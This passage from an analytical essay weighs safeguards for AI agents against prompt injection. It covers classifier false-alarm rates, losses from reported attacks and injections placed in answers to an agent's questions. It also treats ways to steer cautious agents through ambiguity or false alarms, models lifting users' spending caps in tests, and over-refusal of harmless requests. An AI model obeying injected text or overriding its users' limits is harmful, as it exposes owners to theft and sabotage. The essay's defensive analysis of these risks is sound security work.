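Developers face a similar choice when users themselves may be malicious. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a report on the model's safety tests, Anthropic writes that the model resists prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6. In coding tests related to cybersecurity, it refused malicious requests much more reliably but also refused more harmless ones. By contrast, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics but gave undesirable answers to harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

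*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), a commentary on an earlier system card, discusses classifiers that diverted roughly 5% of ordinary queries from Fable 5 to a weaker model, Opus. It argues that the realistic alternative was to use Opus for everything, since Anthropic wouldn't have offered Fable 5 without the classifiers. The same reasoning applies to agents. If a firm would otherwise forbid its agent from making payments, a defence that wrongly blocks one payment in twenty still lets the agent make the other nineteen.

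False alarms can also decrease over time without a loss of security elsewhere. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 has fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch and is more robust to indirect injection.

### What attackers have taken

Few attacks on agents have a published loss. The theft through Grok and Bankrbot involved up to $200,000 in tokens, but most of the funds came back, leaving a loss of at most about $40,000. The fake licence key cost $3, and Mascellino reports no payments outside Zscaler's tests.

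An agent can lose more by accident. Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026) reports that a trading agent sent $250,000 when it should have sent a small tip. Finder mentions no attacker, but one who controlled the same agent could presumably have taken as much.

*Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that nine of ten leading models bypassed their users' policies and lifted spending caps in tests by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale. A cap that the agent can change doesn't limit what an attacker can take. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes how a transfer of 0.02 euros could make a bank's assistant show its customer a convincing phishing message. Vissers and Van hamme work for the security company that found the flaw, and they report no actual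 losses. The damage from such an attack would depend on what the customer did next.

Some attacks make an agent more expensive to run without stealing any money. Tech Times' *AI Agents Can Be Tricked Into Burning Cash* (2026) reports a study in which an attacker made an agent call tools repeatedly, raising the cost of a query by up to 658 times. The agent still completed its task, so a test that checked only for task completion would miss the attack.

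These cases can't be used to estimate an average loss, because unusual or expensive attacks are more likely to become public and firms have little reason to announce modest losses. The losses range from $3 to $200,000 mostly because the agents had permission to spend different amounts.

### What a human check is worth

Asking the user helps only if the user checks the request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent accept 93% of permission requests, but an approval rate alone doesn't show how careful they are.

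Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports a later experiment that tested this directly. While 1,053 paid testers did coding work, a clearly dangerous command replaced an ordinary permission request at one point. Only 143 testers (13.6%) caught it. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that its classifier works well.

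If users were equally inattentive to payment requests, they would approve 86% of forgeries. In the approval email example, asking is never the best option once users approve more than about 79% of them.

### How large must the loss be?

The error rates of Anthropic's classifier can be used to work out when a stricter setting does more good than harm. A fast filter checks each action, and a slower model reconsiders whatever the filter flags. Blocking everything the filter flags would stop 8.5% of harmless actions and miss 6.6% of dangerous ones. With the second check, which Anthropic uses in practice, the system blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and misses 17% of dangerous ones.

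The strict setting therefore stops an extra 10.4% of dangerous actions and wrongly blocks an extra 8.1% of harmless ones. Let *q* be the share of actions that are dangerous, *c* the cost of one false alarm and *L* the loss from one dangerous action. The strict setting is worthwhile when *q* × 0.104 × *L* is greater than (1 − *q*) × 0.081 × *c*, or

*L* > *c* × (1 − *q*)/*q* × 0.081/0.104

Consider an agent that might buy the fake licence key, and another that controls a wallet like the one linked to Grok.

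| Input | Licence key | Wallet | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra false alarms | 8.1% | 8.1% | Measured on 10,000 real tool calls |
| Extra dangerous actions stopped | 10.4% | 10.4% | Measured on 52 real actions; assumed to hold for attacks |
| Share of actions that are attacks, *q* | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Assumed |
| Cost of a false alarm, *c* | $0.05 | $10 | Assumed: an automatic retry; a few minutes of staff time |
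| Loss from one exploited action, *L* | $3 | $150,000 | Reported |
| Loss at which the strict setting pays | $39 | $78,000 | Calculated |

The licence-key agent should use the looser setting, because a 3-dollar loss is far below 39 dollars. The strict setting would save money only if more than about 1.3% of its purchases were attacks. The wallet agent should use the strict setting if it stands to lose the full 150,000 dollars. If its owner could expect to recover 80%, the loss would be 30,000 dollars and the looser setting would be better.

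The weakest input is the extra share of dangerous actions stopped. The 52 actions were cases of the agent exceeding its instructions, not attacks. Anthropic also tested the classifier on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, of which the strict setting missed 1.8% and the looser one 5.7%. With those figures, the strict setting stops another 3.9% of attempts, and the wallet's break-even loss rises to about $208,000, which reverses the recommendation. An adaptive attacker might get past both settings equally often, in which case no loss would be large enough to justify the extra false alarms.

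Lowering the cost of each false alarm has the same effect on the calculation as lowering the false alarm rate. When Anthropic's classifier blocks an action, it returns the reason to the agent, which usually finds another way. A person has to step in only after three refusals in a row or twenty in total. If the wallet agent could resolve most false alarms this way and *c* fell from 10 dollars to 1, the strict setting would be worth using for any loss above about 7,800 dollars.

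The calculation also shows where ambiguity about *q* affects the choice. Suppose each firm knows only that between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 of its agent's actions are attacks. The looser setting is better for the licence-key agent throughout that range, so its owner doesn't need a rule for unknown probabilities. For the wallet, with a loss of 150,000 dollars, which setting is better changes at about 1 in 19,000. An owner following a maxmin rule would choose the strict setting, while an expected utility maximiser would first have to decide which part of the range is most likely.

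## Can an attacker exploit caution itself?

The false alarms that Liu and Anthropic counted were accidental, but an attacker may also want to cause them. If an agent backs away whenever it can't estimate the odds, an attacker can trigger that response by making the odds look unclear.

### A rival who wants the payment blocked

Suppose a competitor of one of the firm's suppliers wants that supplier's genuinely approved invoices to go unpaid. The competitor only has to raise the highest value of *q* that the agent considers, which doesn't require a successful forgery. A maxmin agent asks instead of paying once that value passes 1.05%, and declines once it passes 80%. If nobody is available to ask, the threshold for declining falls to 5%.

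It can be very easy to make a cautious agent ask questions. The firm that found 4 forgeries among 1,000 past approvals has a 95% confidence interval for *q* with an upper limit of 1.02%. If the competitor sends one clumsy forgery and the firm catches it, that limit rises to about 1.16%, and the agent starts asking about every approval. An expected utility maximiser that used the observed share of forgeries would start asking only after seven more.

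Forcing a refusal in this way would take about 3,700 forgeries, but sending an unverifiable warning takes less work. If a message claims that somebody has taken over the manager's email account, and the agent can't rule this out, *q* could be as high as 100%, so a maxmin agent declines. An expected utility maximiser that otherwise puts *q* at 0.5% starts asking if it gives the warning more than about a 0.6% chance of being true, but it declines only if that chance is above about 80%. The competitor can therefore easily make either agent ask, but can easily make only the maxmin agent decline. An agent that minimises its greatest regret wouldn't decline either, because asking is never more than 2 worse than the best choice.

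The agent earns 9,000 by paying 1,000 approvals, five of which are forged. It earns 1,050 less if it asks about every approval, and nothing if it declines them all. A competitor who makes the agent ask about every approval therefore does as much damage as five or six forged payments, and one who makes it decline them all does as much as 47.

### Deliberately ambiguous messages

Economists study a related problem called persuasion, in which a sender decides what information a receiver will get before the receiver acts. In the standard version, which Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011, the sender commits in advance to a rule that links its messages to the truth, and the receiver knows the rule. The sender can be selective but can't lie. *Ambiguous Persuasion* (Beauchêne, Li and Li, 2018) lets the sender commit to a set of possible rules instead, and nobody knows which one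 produces the messages.

In their simplest example, a drug company wants a physician to prescribe its brand-name drug instead of a cheaper generic. Suppose the generic is worth 10 if it works and 0 if it doesn't, and has a known 20% chance of failing. The brand-name drug always works, but its price reduces its value to 6. The generic is worth 8 on average, so without further information the physician prescribes it.

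With an ordinary test, the company can change her mind at most half the time. To do this, the test has to report "ineffective" whenever the generic doesn't work and in 37.5% of the cases where it does. After that report, the generic has a 40% chance of not working, so both drugs are worth 6 to her, and Beauchêne and colleagues assume that she settles ties in the company's favour.

Now suppose the test is always accurate but reports its result as "e" or "i", and nobody knows which letter means "effective". Whichever letter the physician sees, the generic certainly works on one possible reading and certainly fails on the other, so its worst-case value is 0. A maxmin physician therefore always prescribes the brand-name drug. An expected utility maximiser who thought the two readings equally likely would learn nothing from the letter and would keep prescribing the generic.

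This effect is called dilation because, whatever the news is, it widens the range of probabilities. Beauchêne and colleagues borrow an example from Seidenfeld and Wasserman. A fair coin will land twice, but the observer doesn't know how the two results are related, since somebody may turn the coin over after the first instead of tossing it again. Before the observer sees the first result, the second has a 50% chance of being heads. Afterward, that chance could be anything from 0 to 100%.

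Beauchêne and colleagues prove that the sender can always get the action it wants if that action is the receiver's safest, meaning the one with the highest worst-case payoff. In the approval email example, declining is safest, and it is what the competitor wants. Suppose the agent knows that 0.5% of approvals are forged and pays them all, earning 9 on average. Then a checking service attaches one of two codes to each email, and the agent can't tell which code means "forged". If it updates under each reading of the code, *q* could be 0 or 100%, and a maxmin agent declines everything. An agent that used Hurwicz's rule with a weight of one half on the worst case would ask.

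A receiver who anticipated this would rather not hear the message, since the physician gets 8 without the letter and 6 with it. But Beauchêne and colleagues show that when the receiver gains from the best ordinary test, the sender can add a little ambiguity and still leave her better off listening.

### Choosing the plan before the message arrives

The physician could also protect herself by deciding in advance to ignore the letter. Always prescribing the generic is worth 8 on either reading, and always prescribing the brand-name drug is worth 6. Cheng (2021), in *Ambiguous Persuasion under Dynamic Consistency*, proves more generally that the sender gains nothing from ambiguity if both sender and receiver follow maxmin and the receiver carries out the plan that looked best before any message arrived. In Cheng's example, a politician who favours the status quo can get a voter to choose it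 three quarters of the time with ordinary messages. With ambiguous messages, the politician can get the voter to choose it every time, but only if the voter decides after each message instead of sticking to a plan.

The proof uses the minimax theorem to show that the receiver's best plan against the set of rules, which includes mixtures of the original rules, is also a best response to some single rule in the set. If the sender had announced that rule, the receiver could have followed the same plan. The sender judges its ambiguous messages by their worst case over the set, which can't be better than the result under that one rule. Announcing the rule is therefore at least as good for the sender.

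With the two codes, the agent's main plans have these average payoffs:

| Plan | Code A means genuine | Code A means forged |
|---|---|---|
| Pay whatever the code | 9 | 9 |
| Pay only on code A | 9.95 | −0.95 |
| Ask whatever the code | 7.95 | 7.95 |
| Decline whatever the code | 0 | 0 |

A maxmin agent that chooses from this table pays every time, and the codes have no effect. This gives designers a practical reason to bind an agent to its plan, in addition to the argument from dynamic consistency.

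However, some ways of making an agent consistent, so that it keeps its plans, could still leave it easy to steer. Marieke Pahlke's method enlarges the receiver's set of models until it is rectangular. As Cheng points out, the voter then plans from the start to choose the status quo every time, so the politician gets the full benefit of the ambiguous messages.

Committing to a plan also can't correct bad initial beliefs about the odds. Cheng assumes that both sides know the odds before the sender acts. If the competitor has already convinced the agent's designer that *q* could be anything, the best maxmin plan is to decline, and commitment only makes the agent stick to it.

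### Ambiguity that helps both sides

The no-gain proof also depends on the sender judging its messages by the worst case. *Persuasion with Ambiguous Communication* (Cheng, Klibanoff and colleagues, 2024) relaxes this assumption by using the smooth rule, under which people can be more or less averse to ambiguity. It still assumes that the receiver follows a plan.

In their example, the banks' health is equally likely to be good or bad. A regulator reports on it, and an investor picks one of three investments. The table lists the regulator's payoff first and the investor's second.

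| Investment | Banks in bad health | Banks in good health |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ambitious | −1, −1 | 2, 2 |
| Speculative | −4, 2 | −4, −4 |

The regulator and the investor disagree only about speculating when the banks are in bad health. If the regulator always told the truth, the investor would speculate whenever the banks were in bad health. The best ordinary report therefore recommends the ambitious investment in only three quarters of the cases where the banks are healthy, and the cautious one in all other cases. After a cautious recommendation, there is still a 20% chance that the banks are healthy, which is just enough to stop the investor from speculating. The regulator and the investor each earn 1.25 on average.

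The regulator can instead leave it unclear which of two tests the banks will run. A thorough test always finds the truth and gives both sides 1.5 if the investor follows its recommendations. An empty test always recommends caution and gives both sides 0.5. If the investor were sure that the thorough test had a 75% chance of being used, they would be in the same position as with the ordinary report. But an ambiguity-averse investor gives extra weight to the worse test. At one degree of aversion, the regulator can raise the chance of the thorough test to 78%, and the investor still acts as if it were 75%. The regulator's average payoff rises to 1.28, and the investor values the arrangement at about 1.265 after allowing for their dislike of ambiguity.

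The three papers reach different answers because they make different assumptions:

| Paper | Receiver's rule | When the receiver chooses | Sender's attitude to ambiguity | Can the sender gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauchêne and colleagues | Mainly maxmin | After each message | Mainly maxmin | Often |
| Cheng | Maxmin | Before any message | Maxmin | No |
| Cheng and colleagues | Smooth | Before any message | Neutral or not too averse | Sometimes, but never if the receiver has only two actions |

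A receiver with two actions can benefit from better information only by following it fully, so the sender cannot steer it. Under the assumptions of Cheng and colleagues, an agent that can only pay or decline, and that keeps to its plan, is therefore safe from this kind of steering. The guarantee no longer holds if the agent can also ask the user, because that gives it a third action.

Even then, the sender needs a pair of tests that both sides rank in the same order. An attacker that only wants to hurt the agent never agrees with it about which test is better, so it can't gain. Cheng and colleagues also find no gain when the receiver is aware that the sender privately knows how the ambiguity will be resolved. Attackers usually know what their own messages mean. Deliberate ambiguity therefore looks like a minor danger for an agent with a well-chosen fixed plan, but a serious one for a maxmin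 agent that reconsiders after every message.

All three models assume that the sender commits to its rules, which an attacker can seldom do. That may not protect a careless agent, because an attacker can send a meaningless code to any agent that treats unexplained codes as possible evidence.

### Attacks through the answer

Asking has been the best cautious option in most of the email examples, assuming the answer comes from the user. In *ASPI*, Sehwag, Shan and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an attacker gets text into the answer. They built 728 scenarios from AgentDojo, each combining an ordinary task with an attacker's goal. In one version, the user gave complete instructions and the injection arrived in a tool result. In another, the researchers removed one necessary detail, such as a recipient or a date, so the agent had to ask for it. The injection then arrived either in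 a later tool result or in the answer, alongside the missing detail.

The table shows the percentage of cases in which the agent did what the attacker wanted.

| Model | Complete instructions, injection in tool result | Agent asked, injection in tool result | Agent asked, injection in answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 4.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.0 |
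| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1 | 3.7 | 24.3 |
| o3 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 34.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.2 | 7.4 | 35.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.7 | 14.5 | 42.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.1 | 12.2 | 63.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 41.9 | 36.8 | 63.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 65.4 | 50.9 | 77.3 |

Asking a question alone did not make most models much easier to fool, and DeepSeek V3.2 became harder to fool. The large increases came when the injection was in the answer, which the agent had requested and expected to need. The last two columns cover only the scenarios in which the model asked, which were 54% to 81% of the total, depending on the model. But Sehwag and colleagues found nearly the same ranking in the 68 scenarios where all ten models asked.

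When Claude Opus 4.7 used a tool to ask the user a question and the software returned the answer as the tool's result, the model resisted injections. When the attacker's text arrived as an ordinary user message, the attack succeeded in 58.3% of cases. An agent is supposed to do what its user says, so its safety here depends on whether the software can tell who wrote the answer.

An attacker could reach the answer to an agent's question in several ways. The user might copy text from a document the attacker has altered, the agent might ask in a shared channel where other people can reply, or software might assemble the answer from several sources. Sehwag and colleagues measured how often an injection works once it is in the answer, not how often attackers manage to put it there. They also created the gaps in information themselves, so nobody has yet tested an attacker who first provokes the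 question and then corrupts the reply.

We can still apply their results to the approval email example. Suppose an attacker reaches 1% of the answers, and each successful injection leaves the firm 200 worse off. At Gemini 3 Flash's success rate, asking is worth about 0.7 less, and the agent should start asking when *q* is about 1.4% instead of 1.05%. At Claude Opus 4.7's rate, the threshold hardly changes. If the attacker reached 10% of the answers, an agent running on Gemini 3 Flash should ask only when *q* is between about 4.8% and 8.6%.

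Having to ask also reduced the share of tasks that eight of the ten models completed when no attacker was present. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 97.8% to 84.0% and Gemini 3 Flash from 92.6% to 55.2%.

Two simple defences helped somewhat. Filtering out suspicious passages reduced the success rate of attacks through the answer from 35.7% to 27.0% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 24.3% to 12.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Limiting the agent's tools reduced it to 23.9% and 19.3%, respectively. Siegel (2026) explains in *When AI Agents Ask, Attackers Can Answer*, a summary from the company behind the study, that filters struggle because a single reply often contains both the missing detail and the malicious instruction. Siegel advises treating every answer as potentially untrusted. For payments, the manager could confirm in the firm's own approval system, which would return only "yes" or "no".

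### False alarms on purpose

Some attackers only want to stop a system from working. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2024) shows how an attacker could do this by making safety filters block legitimate requests. The paper assumes that the attacker can alter the templates a user's software wraps around each request and can study the filter's internal workings. Adding a short, harmless-looking piece of text made Llama Guard 3, a filter from Meta, block more than 97% of legitimate requests. In another test, fine-tuning a ChatGPT model on 20 poisoned examples made it refuse 78% of legitimate requests. Those systems are now old, and both attacks need more access than someone who can only send emails has.

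A later experiment comes closer to the theory of ambiguous persuasion. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, added one planted document per question to the collection from which a model retrieves information. The documents invented conflicts and uncertainties, rather than arguing for a wrong answer, so that the model would discuss the topic without giving a definite answer. This worked on more than 79% of questions, and fewer than 15% of the replies were outright refusals. The researchers used 100 questions from each of three collections, and mostly older open models such as Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. They point out that users would probably blame the vague replies on gaps in the collection, so an attack could continue for a long time before anybody investigated.

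Attackers can also overload a filter without setting off false alarms. *From Shield to Target* (2026) reports that some systems let actions through unchecked when the filter is overloaded.

An attacker can also use false alarms to prepare a theft. If the agent asks the user about every email a detector flags as suspicious, the attacker can trigger the detector repeatedly until the user stops reading the questions, and then send a forged approval. Asking about a forged approval is worth −11.5 on average if the user approves one forgery in twenty, but −97 if the user approves half of them. A daily limit on questions would protect the user's attention, but the agent would need a rule for suspicious emails beyond the limit. If it declined them, the attacker could block payments by using up the day's questions.

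### Manipulating an expected utility maximiser

Giving up ambiguity aversion wouldn't make an agent immune to manipulation. Half the time, the drug company changes the decision of a physician who maximises expected utility, even though she fully understands the test it uses. An attacker who can also lie has more options.

An attacker can supply false evidence. Suppose the agent puts *q*, the probability of forgery, at 3% and plans to ask before paying. It then notices that the email quotes a correct order number. In the firm's records, genuine approvals are ten times as likely as forgeries to include one, so by Bayes' rule *q* falls to about 0.3%, and the agent pays. If a forger had obtained the order number, this is an expensive mistake. A maxmin agent that allows for this possibility keeps 3% in its range of probabilities and asks. An expected utility maximiser could also avoid the mistake,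 but only if its model of the attacker includes stolen order numbers.

An attacker can also claim that the stakes are enormous. Suppose *q* is 50% for a suspicious email and nobody is available to ask. Paying is worth −90, so the agent should decline. But the attacker adds that a missed payment will cause a loss of 10 million. If the agent gives this claim a probability of even 1 in 100,000, declining is worth −100, so the agent pays. If that isn't enough to persuade the agent, the attacker can just as easily claim a loss ten times larger. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, a name Eliezer Yudkowsky coined in 2007.

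The agent can resist such claims if the probability it gives them falls at least as fast as the claimed loss rises. A designer can also cap the loss the agent assigns to any outcome. With a cap of 1,000, the claim would need a probability above 9% to change the decision. But the agent would then treat a real catastrophe as no worse than a loss of 1,000.

Maxmin doesn't protect against these threats and may make them more effective. If the agent's set includes a model in which the claim is certainly true, then in the worst case declining scores −10 million and paying scores −190. The agent therefore pays even if the claim is implausible, as long as it can't rule the claim out. Beauchêne and colleagues show that a sender can get a maxmin receiver to take the safest action. An attacker who makes a large enough threat can choose which action that is.

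An attacker can generally change what a maxmin agent does by creating doubt, but has to change an expected utility maximiser's beliefs. Creating doubt is usually easier, although the difference is small when the agent switches at a probability as low as 1%. Where no threat is involved, doubt mostly leads to refusals, which lose 10 each in the email example, while misplaced trust loses 190. A thief therefore gains more from an overly trusting agent, and a saboteur from an overly cautious one. The many disruptive injections in Khodayari and colleagues' web survey suggest that sabotage is a realistic motive.

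Evidence that an attacker can't forge helps protect the agent from both needless doubt and misplaced trust. If managers have signed 900 of the 1,000 approvals, a warning about forged emails gives the agent no reason to doubt those 900. Even if the warning makes the agent decline the other 100, the firm loses 750 compared with asking about them, rather than the 9,000 it would lose if the agent refused to pay anybody.
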